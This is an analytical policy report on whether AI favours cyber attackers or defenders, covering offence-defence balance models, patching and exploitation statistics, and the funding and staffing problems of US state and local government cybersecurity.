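A model that can complete AISI's simulated attacks could help either a county's security testers or an intruder, so better models do not by themselves favour either side. Scholars of international relations call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 to explain why states feel threatened by each other's armies, and researchers later applied it to hacking. Their research supports claims about particular kinds of attack and how well the target is run, which are narrower than the common assumption among officials that hacking favours the attacker.

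### Slayton on skill and organisation

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) defines the balance between attack and defence by comparing the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's benefit minus cost. Stealing a county's tax records may take an intruder a few hours and be worth a great deal, so that operation favours the attacker. The same intruder might be at a disadvantage against a better-run target, so Slayton rejects any verdict on cyberspace as a whole.

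Slayton thinks attackers mostly succeed because their goals are simple and many defenders manage their systems badly. A complex network has more flaws than its owner can find, which gives the attacker an advantage by chance alone. But the owner has complete access and can scan the network constantly, install updates and train staff. The argument depends on organisations being able to do this, which is easier for a bank than for a school district.

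Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Slayton identifies the attackers as the United States and Israel. The attack probably cost them more than it cost Iran, and it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. Much of the money was spent on spying, because the attackers had to learn how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges, and that knowledge was not generally stored on computers.

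Skilled labour dominated the costs for both attacker and defender, and AI makes some of that labour much cheaper. AI helps less when an attack depends on knowledge that a few engineers have never written down. Slayton's reasoning therefore suggests that AI should help data theft more than sabotage. This is plausible, but a single case from before language models can't prove it. Slayton also called controlled attacks on one's own systems one of the best ways to protect them, years before AI agents could carry out such attacks.

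A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, says that scholars have never agreed on how to measure the balance between attack and defense. The balance is hard to measure under Slayton's definition because two governments may value the same stolen file very differently.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe on growing investment

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, avoid the question of value by counting zero-days. They ask what happens when both sides search harder for flaws in the same software. Suppose the software contains N unknown flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. On average that leaves:

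usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find ten, the defender will on average also have found one of the attacker's ten, which leaves the attacker with nine. If each finds 50, the attacker is left with 25, and if each finds 90, the attacker again has nine. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

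The simple model makes four assumptions:

- The two sides' discoveries are unrelated.
- Programmers add no new flaws during the period.
- Effort produces discoveries at a steady rate.
- Attackers cannot use a flaw once the defender has found it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern when they allowed for related discoveries and for diminishing returns. The assumption that defenders repair every flaw they find is the doubtful one for governments, because finding a flaw does not repair it. The right-hand column below shows the model's results if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

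| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, the number of flaws attackers can exploit keeps rising no matter how hard both sides search. A government that buys better tools for finding flaws but adds no capacity to repair them could remain indefinitely in a situation where more searching by both sides helps attackers.

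### Lohn on AI

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI would change each one. For example, attackers need only one success, but they usually have to get past several defences to achieve it. Lohn did not judge which arguments were right and called his assessments preliminary.

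The scale of attacks is one of the harder problems for defenders. If intruders make ten times as many attempts, defenders have to cut the success rate by 90% to keep the number of break-ins the same. But more attempts also give defenders more chances to notice an attack, trace it and warn others.

*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reaches no single answer. For defenders to gain more, it says, AI would have to do routine defensive work reliably, and defenders would have to keep up with new discoveries. Attackers can usually tolerate a tool that makes mistakes, but a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Lohn therefore wants developers to reward models for doing simple jobs without errors, and more money for "live patching", which installs an update without restarting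 the system.

Lohn seems to have become more worried after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign. The earlier brief had called layers of defence promising, but CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which Lohn warned that they may fail against attackers who adapt and work on a large scale. Reports that ARTEX found the one neglected portal suggest that the worry was reasonable.

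### Chismon on technical and political problems

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a more definite answer in September 2026. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026), begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. "Political" here means office politics, such as who approves a change and who takes the blame if it goes wrong.

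An attacker's exploit either works or fails, and this clear signal suits an AI agent, which can try something, read the result and try again. A defender who tightens a firewall rule gets no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the rule worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed exploit often sets the attacker back very little, but a failed patch can cut off every employee who works from home. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He wrote that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by hackers and one caused by their own staff.

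The NCSC's post suggests that defenders judge each use of AI by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, rather than avoid AI altogether. Having AI summarise reports about hackers is safe on all five criteria, unlike letting it restart a server at an emergency call centre.

The best counter-argument is that defenders own the network. Lohn points out that they choose which machines connect to each other, can record almost anything that happens, and can slow down suspicious activity, for example by allowing only five password attempts an hour or holding any mass deletion until a person approves it. They can also run a powerful model over a gigabyte of their own software, whereas an intruder would have to copy the software out or analyse it on the victim's machines, and could get caught doing either.

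However, defenders don't always know the systems they own. Rob Joyce, when he led the NSA's hacking unit, said that his team put in the time to know a target's network better than the people who designed and secured it. A county is entitled to inspect all of its servers, but if it has forgotten about one, an intruder may examine it first.

Chismon's argument also applies much more to repairs than to tests. A penetration test gives as clear a result as a real attack, since the agent either reaches the tax records or does not. Governments can therefore copy attackers more closely in testing than in any other part of defence. Political difficulties arise again when someone has to take the tax website offline to fix it. Repeating the test after the repair can confirm that the old route no longer works, but not that residents can still pay their bills.

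When Chismon's post appeared, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. This fits his prediction, but free attack frameworks and cheap models might have caused the rise even if defenders had found AI as easy to use as attackers did.

### How AI changes the exposure window

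The exposure window is the time to fix a flaw minus the time to exploit it, or zero if the fix comes first. In the table, the numbers are invented and both times are counted from the day the flaw becomes public.

| Case | Days to exploit | Days to fix | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 30 | 10 days |
| AI speeds up attackers only | 5 | 30 | 25 days |
| AI takes ten days off both | 10 | 20 | 10 days |
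| AI halves both | 10 | 15 | 5 days |
| AI speeds up defenders more | 15 | 12 | None |

Halving both the time to exploit a flaw and the time to repair it helps the defender, because repair took longer to begin with. An attacker who needs two days can save at most two, while a county that takes 30 days can save up to 30. Lohn makes a similar point about attackers already being fast. But this limit applies only to flaws that attackers learn about when everyone else does. If they find a flaw first, they can exploit it before the patch is released, which makes the time to exploit negative. For example, if attackers exploit a flaw seven days before the patch and the defender repairs it three days after, the system is exposed for ten days.

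*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report of findings from Mandiant, the Google company that investigates serious intrusions, estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch was released. The average was 63 days after the patch's release in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

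AI probably explains little of that drop. Most of it happened before anyone had an agent that could run an intrusion, and Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The figure is also an average, so one extreme case can change it greatly. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their patches are released and a tenth 115 days before its patch, the average is minus seven days, even though defenders had five days to patch nine of the ten flaws. The average also excludes the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits.

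Verizon found that the typical time to repair a critical flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Subtracting Mandiant's times from these figures gives a rough estimate of how long attackers could exploit a flaw before it was repaired, about 33 days in the earlier year and 50 in the later one. The totals are not reliable, because the two companies study different organisations and may start counting from different points. Still, in this estimate, 11 of the 17 extra days came from slower repairs and only six from faster attackers.

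A shorter window can still be more dangerous if attackers break into more servers each day. If they break into 1% of the remaining vulnerable servers each day, they will get into about 10% of all the vulnerable servers over a ten-day window. If AI cuts the window to five days but lets them break into 10% of the remaining servers each day, they will get into about 41%.

### How a backlog grows

A backlog of security weaknesses grows when a department finds them faster than it repairs them. Suppose a state department has 200 open weaknesses, finds 50 more each month and repairs 40. Its backlog would grow by 10 a month.

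| Case | Found per month | Repaired per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 40 | 320 |
| AI doubles findings only | 100 | 40 | 920 |
| AI raises both by half | 75 | 60 | 380 |
| AI raises repairs only, by half | 50 | 60 | 80 |

An equal percentage improvement shrinks the exposure window but makes this backlog grow faster, because the gap widens from 10 (50 minus 40) to 15 (75 minus 60). A department that left the least urgent flaws alone could therefore repair the others sooner than before and still have more flaws open at the end of the year.

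Anthropic's public list of the flaws its models have found looks like the second case. VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws on the list, which also held another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*. If none of those others had been fixed, the share fixed was about 4%. The true share is probably higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the list. Many of the reports may also have been too recent for maintainers to have acted on them. Even so, much of the benefit still depended on someone writing patches.

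A rich company can speed up its fixes, as Microsoft has. Before June 2026 its monthly updates covered about 100 flaws on average. September's covered 975 and October's 1,415, according to Cisco Talos, a security company cited in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so a county doesn't have to install 1,415 separate patches. But a small open-source project may have only one volunteer to read reports of flaws, and the county can't install a patch until that volunteer has written it.

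### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Researchers give most publicly disclosed flaws a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Another count was slightly lower. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. But only 442 entries, about 0.5%, came from Anthropic, so access to its restricted models explains little of the increase.

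The pace also seems to have increased during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks these figures, recorded 57,883 entries in the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. The lower of the two November counts implies about 16,000 a month since then.

VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. Applying 1.4% to each year's total gives about 670 in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026. The percentage matters less to a county than how many of the exploited flaws are on its own machines.

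Sources disagree about how much the exploitation of software flaws has increased. Talos found that the number of published flaws had risen by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws had risen by only 37%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw being discovered* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. CISA's list is narrower than some others, which may explain part of the difference. It includes a flaw only if there is reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

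Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate the percentage of published flaws that are exploited. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of published flaws has grown partly because flaws are easier to register. A catalogue of exploited flaws also records the date a flaw was listed, which may be long after the first attack. These are good reasons to give the number of exploited flaws more weight than the percentage.

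In a separate July analysis, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. According to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), one of its researchers said AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. That was before ARTEX spread. The flaws were also new, so attackers had had little time to use them. The count could include only publicly disclosed flaws, so it would miss any that intruders found with AI and kept secret.

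### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Repairing a zero-day hurts attackers only if they had found it or would have found it later. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris of Harvard studied more than 4,300 flaws, largely in web browsers and Android phones, and estimated that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

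The two studies measured different things, and neither observed attackers directly. RAND could see a rediscovery only if someone made it public, so it would have missed a second spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret. The Harvard team used reports from people who wanted flaws fixed, and the reports covered software that many researchers search, which makes it more likely that two of them will find the same flaw.

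On these estimates, if a government finds and fixes 100 zero-days, attackers would have found between six and 20 of them within the year. The other 80 or more repairs would have protected nobody that year, although some would protect people later. RUSI cites RAND's finding that a zero-day exploit stayed useful for 6.9 years on average. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from searching for such flaws, largely because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones.

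Garfinkel and Dafoe's model explains why this might change. If both sides search at random, the chance that the attacker has also found a flaw that the defender has found equals the share of all flaws that the attacker has found. A rediscovery rate of 6% therefore suggests that searchers were finding only a small share of the flaws, and at that stage more effort by both sides helps attackers. AI should raise the share of flaws found. It may also make the two sides' searches overlap more, because attackers and defenders often use AI models from the same few companies, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model more overlap favours defenders.

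Lohn gives an example of why the overlap between what attackers and defenders find matters so much. If a defender has dealt with a million possible ways in, an attacker who knows only a thousand can still get in if even one of them is missing from the defender's million. If the defender has dealt with all thousand, the attacker has none left to use.

Known weaknesses are different because attackers do not have to discover them. A default password is in the product's manual, and anyone can scan for a server that lacks last year's patch. If attackers would find 90% of a county's exposed known weaknesses within a year, repairing ten of them would remove nine routes that attackers would have found, compared with at most two for ten zero-days, even on the Harvard estimate. The 90% figure is invented but probably not too high.

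A software maker's patch for a previously unknown flaw protects everyone who installs it, so software makers should do most of the searching for such flaws. A county will usually get more from testing how it has set up its own systems than from searching for unknown flaws.

Mandiant's data seems consistent with this, even though the three flaws its investigators saw exploited most in 2025 were all zero-days at first. Exploits of any kind started only 32% of the intrusions it investigated, and attackers keep using a flaw after the patch comes out. At least two groups exploited a pair of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more, which immediate patching would have stopped, did so afterwards.

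### The short run and the long run

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect of automated searching for software flaws was unclear, because finding more flaws helps attackers at first, but more overlap between the flaws each side finds helps defenders. They were more confident that, in the long run, the balance should clearly favour defence if defenders can find most of the flaws in their software, and do it faster than programmers add new ones.

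Talos expects the rush of discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. Its owner sells products that protect systems between disclosure and patching, so it has no obvious reason to play down the surge. In the hypothetical department where AI raised both findings and repairs by half, the backlog stood at 380 after a year. If findings then fell to 30 a month and repairs stayed at 60, the department would clear the backlog in about 13 months, and the danger would have lasted around two years in total.

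That assumes programmers do not replace the old flaws with new ones. Lohn expects AI to greatly increase the amount of code in the world, and connections between systems could multiply too. One defense is software mathematically proven to be free of certain kinds of flaws, which even a superhuman attacker could not exploit in those ways. When Lohn wrote in 2025, only a few small pieces of software and hardware had such proofs.

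Other forecasts differ mostly in which period they emphasise. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founder, told Computer Weekly that both sides scan for flaws and that this "has to come out in our favour", because defenders can patch what they find (*Ciaran Martin*, 2025). He was more worried about new attackers, who can use AI to cause serious disruption with far fewer resources. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found that AI had historically helped defenders but warned that more autonomous models could shift the advantage to attackers. Martin's optimism depends on defenders patching the flaws they find, and the repair figures since then have not been encouraging.

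The long-run benefits to defenders will also reach organisations at different times. Microsoft might fix the flaws in its old code within a couple of years, but a county whose records system no longer gets patches will not benefit until it can afford to replace the system.

### Signs that the balance is moving

Researchers could start by measuring how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly owners patch them, using the same flaws and the same kinds of organisation for both. This would avoid combining Mandiant's data on attackers with Verizon's data on defenders. They should publish the spread as well as the average. If half of all exploited flaws are zero-days and attackers exploit the rest a month after the patch, faster patching could prevent many intrusions, but if attackers exploit the rest within hours, owners will need to rely more on keeping systems offline and limiting how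 far an intruder can go.

CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It could publish how many of these its scans find in government systems each month, and how long they have been open. A fall in the number found would be better news than any fall in the total backlog of flaws, because attackers will never use most of that backlog.

Exploit prices are another clue to which side AI helps more. According to the RUSI commentary, a zero-day exploit for a browser can cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. That price should fall if AI has made such exploits easy to produce, and rise if defenders are reducing the supply. Prices also depend on demand from spies, so a single year's change would not prove much.

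The most useful test would estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search the same software separately. One finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 of the flaws are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at around 100. Together the teams have found 80, which leaves about 20 for an attacker to find. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. But if both teams used the same AI model, they would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and the estimate would be too low. One team should therefore use a different developer's model or consist of people.

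## Money, staff and old systems in state and local government

When Microsoft fixes a flaw, someone in every affected county has to install the update. In a small county, that person may also reset passwords, set up laptops and look after the phones in the emergency call centre. AI tests can help such governments only if they have the staff and money to act on the results. They have too little of both, and since 2025 they have lost much of the federal help that made up for the shortage.

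### Why these governments are exposed

Hackers backed by foreign governments have attacked American states and towns for political effect as well as information. In 2025 an intruder with links to Iran broke into the Arizona Secretary of State's systems and replaced candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini, according to *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF also describes Russian attacks in 2024 on water plants in Tipton, Indiana, and Muleshoe, Texas, towns of about 5,000 people each. *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026) reports that cyberattacks had hit water systems in nine states by late August 2026, which led state and federal lawmakers to propose new money for protecting them.

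Many counties hold health files as well as tax, court, police and election records. Some also run benefit programmes for the state, so their staff log in to state systems every day. An intruder who takes over a caseworker's account in one of these counties may then be able to get into the state's network.

Old equipment makes state and local systems harder to protect. Water plants may use control systems that are 25 or 30 years old, according to StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026). Engineers designed these systems before most machines were online, and operators later connected them to the internet to monitor them remotely. Some small plants have only four or five employees, and possibly none of them knows anything about computer security. ITIF cites a review of 45 families of industrial control products that found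 at least one easily exploited flaw in each.

### What the surveys show

The best figures on state governments come from a survey that the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) runs every two years with the consulting firm Deloitte. The security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands took part in the latest round, which began in October 2025. Deloitte (2026) reports that 22% were very or extremely confident that they could protect public data, down from 48% in 2022. Deloitte's press release, *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), gives the latest figure as 26%.

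The chiefs had even less confidence in the defences of local governments and public universities. The share who were "not very confident" in them rose from 35% in 2022 to 63% in the latest survey. The chiefs answered months before ARTEX came out, so the attacks of autumn 2026 didn't cause the fall in confidence. They also rated AI attacks and foreign espionage as slightly smaller future worries than in the previous survey.

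Eight states reported cutting cybersecurity spending, whereas none had in 2024. Only 22% of security chiefs said their staff had the skills they needed, down from 47%. Yet the share who named a lack of available professionals as a top barrier also fell, from 50% in 2022 to 22%. According to Deloitte, candidates are easier to find, but states lack the posts and the money to hire them. AI could save testers time in such states, but it would not create posts for people to fix the flaws found in testing.

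Much less information is available on local governments. The main source is a yearly assessment in which governments rate their own security from 1 to 7, with 5 as the recommended level. The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025) reports 4,151 participants in the 2024 round, of which 3,538 were local. Even if each local participant were a separate government, they would make up only about 4% of the country's 90,000 local governments. Among all participants, 73% named insufficient funding as a concern, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*.

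Many state and local bodies spend less than $100,000 a year on cybersecurity and some have no budget for it, according to a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow*. Security Today's *Report Reveals Local Governments Face Surge in Ransomware Attacks with Minimal Resources* (2025) reports that the training company KnowBe4 found more than 80% of government organisations had fewer than five dedicated security employees. KnowBe4 sells to these organisations, but its figure is credible because most local governments are small towns, school districts and special districts.

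### The end of free shared help

For years, these governments got much of their cybersecurity help from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. When one member sees a new kind of attack, MS-ISAC warns the others. It also watches members' networks around the clock and helps them recover from intrusions. The federal government paid for most of this, and more than 18,500 government bodies used MS-ISAC for free.

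In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget. The Center for Internet Security then spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The rest of the federal money stopped on 30 September 2025, when CISA let its agreement with the non-profit expire.

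The cuts had slowed the centre's warnings even before that date. In July 2025, when hackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, the centre had to tell roughly 100 public bodies that they were vulnerable. Randy Rose, a vice-president at the Center for Internet Security, told *The Washington Post* that the warnings took six hours on a Saturday night, much longer than they would have before the centre lost 65% of its threat intelligence and incident response staff. An intruder who can gain administrator rights in three hours would have had time to do so before the last warning went out.

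The centre now charges for membership. A body with an operating budget under $25 million pays up to $1,495 a year, and one with a budget over $1 billion pays $29,995. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reports that the smallest bodies can request a free first year, and that anyone can join a free tier with access to the centre's data and events. That tier allows information sharing to continue, but a county without night staff is harmed more by having nobody to monitor its network.

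A state can also buy membership for all its public bodies, and 16 states have done so. The price starts at $175,000 a year for states with fewer than a million people and reaches $850,000 for those with 15 to 25 million. According to the Center for Internet Security, these memberships cover nearly 28,000 organisations, compared with a peak of just over 19,000 when membership was free. However, the 28,000 figure counts organisations that are eligible to enrol, and a school district that never enrols gets no monitoring. In the other 34 states, each town or county has to pay the fee itself or go without membership.

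Some existing members also received federally funded software that detects intruders on individual computers. In its *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*, the Center for Internet Security promised that those who bought membership would keep the software at no extra cost until 30 September 2026, but it did not guarantee access after that date.

### Fewer people at CISA

The administration said that CISA would help states and localities directly. CISA announced in 2025 that it had moved to a "new model" of grants, free tools and expert advice. But the agency lost about a third of its staff as it took on this work, and by November 2026 it was trying to hire again, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

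In early 2025 CISA ended contracts that employed some of its red-team staff, who carry out security tests. One of them said about 100 people had lost their jobs. CISA replied that its red team was still working, and the two exercises it published in August 2026 show that it kept some ability to run them. The agency has not published how many state and local governments are waiting for a test, which would be the most useful measure of what they lost.

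States appear to have adjusted by asking for less federal help. Deloitte found that fewer of them now turn to federal organisations when they have an incident. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) lists restoring CISA's staff and funding second among its five main recommendations to the administration and Congress. New hires will help only gradually, because a new adviser needs time to learn which systems each county in a region runs.

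### A grant programme without new money

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021, with about $1 billion to spend over four years. States had to direct 80% of their grant money to local services. One state security chief told Deloitte that the grants had extended device protection, staff training and vulnerability management to 85% of the state's local governments.

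Accounts of the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program's status differ. Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, reports that it expired in September 2025 and that Congress has not renewed it. ITIF reports that Congress extended it to September 2026 but added no money. Either way, a county could still benefit from grants its state had already won, but there were no new ones to apply for.

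In 2025 the House passed the PILLAR Act, which would fund the programme until 2033, but the Senate did not act on it. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year. On 2 November technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the programme, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

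The stopgap law that funds the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, runs out on 11 December 2026, and Congress could include a grant extension in whatever replaces it. The law that protects companies when they share information about attacks expires on the same day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). If Congress doesn't extend the grants then, it could do so after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bennie Thompson, who is likely to lead the House Homeland Security Committee, has promised to prioritise the programme.

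Nearly 40% of state security chiefs called the programme's grants inadequate. Some chiefs also said that the application was too complicated for small towns, that states struggled to pay their required share, and that local governments hesitated to start a service whose funding might stop. These complaints would remain if Congress renewed the programme in its old form.

The rules on what the money can buy have also changed. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security barred states from spending grants on MS-ISAC services. In June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps to run the programme, narrowed the ban to memberships that bundle services, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*. A county can therefore use grant money for a penetration test if it buys the test separately, according to the Center for Internet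 Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*. The non-profit now says in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants can also pay for membership.

### The dispute over who should pay

The administration's general view, which President Trump set out in an executive order of March 2025, was that states, localities and even individuals are best placed to own and manage preparedness. CISA said that the end of the MS-ISAC agreement was planned and would strengthen accountability. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, was also trying to cut spending and make the department rely less on organisations outside the private sector.

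Parts of this argument are reasonable. A state that pays for its own security has a reason to check whether the spending works, and the federal government cannot decide which county server to replace first. FEMA objected to bundled memberships because it could not tell what each service cost, a fair concern for an agency spending public money. But the federal government withdrew the money before most states had built anything to replace it. In the NASCIO-Deloitte survey, only about a fifth of chiefs said their states were moving ahead, even partly, with a shared approach covering local governments.

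State officials mainly object that attacks can spread across county lines. Tennessee has no legal duty to protect its local governments but does so because, as a state witness told the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), "risk in one jurisdiction creates risk for the entire state." The same reasoning applies between states, and more strongly when the attacker is a foreign government such as Russia's, which a town like Muleshoe can't be expected to deter.

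Members of both parties have supported federal funding. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the PILLAR Act. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, accused the administration of "gutting CISA" and wants to reverse the cuts. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, introduced a bill in June to restore MS-ISAC's funding (DiMolfetta, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*, 2026). It would provide $50 million a year, more than twice the centre's budget before the cuts. ITIF's *Congress Can Strengthen State and Local Cybersecurity in One Bill* (2026) suggests combining long-term grants with support for the centre and dividing work more clearly between CISA and the centre's parent to avoid duplication.

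### What a test would have found

Nevada published an unusually full account of the ransomware attack it suffered in 2025. On 14 May a state employee looking for a system administration tool downloaded a malicious copy from a fake website. Security software removed the program in June, but the hidden access it had created remained. In August the intruder moved through the network, took passwords from the server that stored them, and deleted backups before locking the state's systems on 24 August. More than 60 state agencies lost services.

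The state refused to pay a ransom and recovered in 28 days, with about 90% of the affected data restored. Outside companies cost about $1.3 million, and 4,212 hours of overtime by 50 employees cost another $211,000. A cyber insurance policy and prior agreements with specialists helped.

A test of Nevada's internet-facing systems would probably have missed the cause, because the employee brought the malware in. An exercise that began on an administrator's computer would have been much more likely to find the problem. It could have shown that an attacker could get from one compromised machine to the password server and the backups, and that staff did not investigate after the security software raised an alarm. An AI agent could do much of the technical work in such an exercise, but someone would also have to watch how the staff responded.

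Ransomware disrupted Atlanta's courts and utility billing in March 2018, two months after the city's auditor reported that monthly scans kept finding between 1,500 and 2,000 severe vulnerabilities. The scans went back more than a year, and the auditor found no evidence that anyone had dealt with the underlying problems. The city refused a ransom demand of about $55,000 and, according to ITIF, spent about $17 million on recovery. US prosecutors charged two Iranian men over the attack but did not accuse them of working for Iran's government.

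It isn't clear whether the intruders used one of those flaws. An AI test in January 2018 would mainly have given Atlanta another list of flaws. It could have helped by showing which few led to the court system, if the city had then given someone time to fix them.

A much simpler test, an ordinary scan for controllers exposed to the internet, would have helped some water utilities in 2023. Hackers whom US agencies tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over industrial controllers at several of them, including one in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controllers were on the open internet, and the agencies said the hackers had probably used default passwords, which cost almost nothing to change. Staff in Aliquippa switched to manual operation, and the water stayed safe.

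No AI-assisted attack on an American state or county has a public record like these, because CISA's November alert named no victims. Until a victim publishes its own account, the older cases are the closest guide to what a test might have caught.

### One county's $100,000

Suppose a county has 300 computers, 150 employees and an operating budget just under $25 million. It has $100,000 a year to spend and is considering using AI to test its security, hiring a technician, or replacing its old records system.

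There is no standard price for an AI test of a county network. In the university experiment, the better version of ARTEMIS produced 11 reports in ten hours. Running it for that long, with a person to supervise it and check the reports, would cost about $1,850. The table lists twice that amount, $3,700, to allow for a testing firm's overheads and profit.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median wage of a computer support technician at about $60,000 in 2024, and benefits add roughly 60% in state and local government, so the technician would cost about $96,500. The $400,000 for a records system is an assumption, because prices vary widely. The last row uses the Center for Internet Security's lowest published prices for membership, monitoring the network, protecting 300 computers and blocking malicious websites.

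| Purchase | Yearly price | What $100,000 buys | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tests | $3,700 each | 27 tests | Nobody new to make repairs |
| Technician | $96,500 | One person | Weaknesses that nobody has noticed |
| New records system | $400,000 in total | A quarter of the system | Everything, until the county has the rest |
| Monitoring and protection | $33,775 | The full package, with $66,225 left over | The flaws themselves |

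The county has no use for 27 tests because they would produce about 300 reports, and a team that makes ten repairs a month can deal with only 120 a year, even if it ignores the repairs already on its list. Four tests would cost $14,800 and produce about 44 reports, which the same team could handle alongside other repairs.

The county could therefore buy four tests and the monitoring package, and share a technician equally with a neighbouring county for $48,250. The total would be $96,825. But if the county has nobody who can make repairs, it should hire the full-time technician first and ask CISA for free scans.

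None of this replaces the records system. Saving $100,000 a year, the county would need four years to pay for a new one, and many local governments cannot borrow for such a purchase. In the meantime, the county can take the old system off the internet, though that is inconvenient for staff who work from home.

If the $100,000 is a grant that ends after a year, the county would then have to pay the technician itself or dismiss someone who had just learned its systems. A one-off grant suits a single purchase, such as part of a new system, but repairs need money every year. This is a strong argument for long-term funding, even if the yearly amount is smaller.

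### Sharing specialists between governments

Small governments can get more from limited money by sharing specialists. Before Pennsylvania set up shared security services, it found that each of its 67 counties had built its own, according to ITIF. All but a few state security chiefs now oversee a central team that watches state networks for attacks, and some of these teams also cover counties and schools. Six states take part in regional centres. Texas has put regional centres at public universities, where students help staff them.

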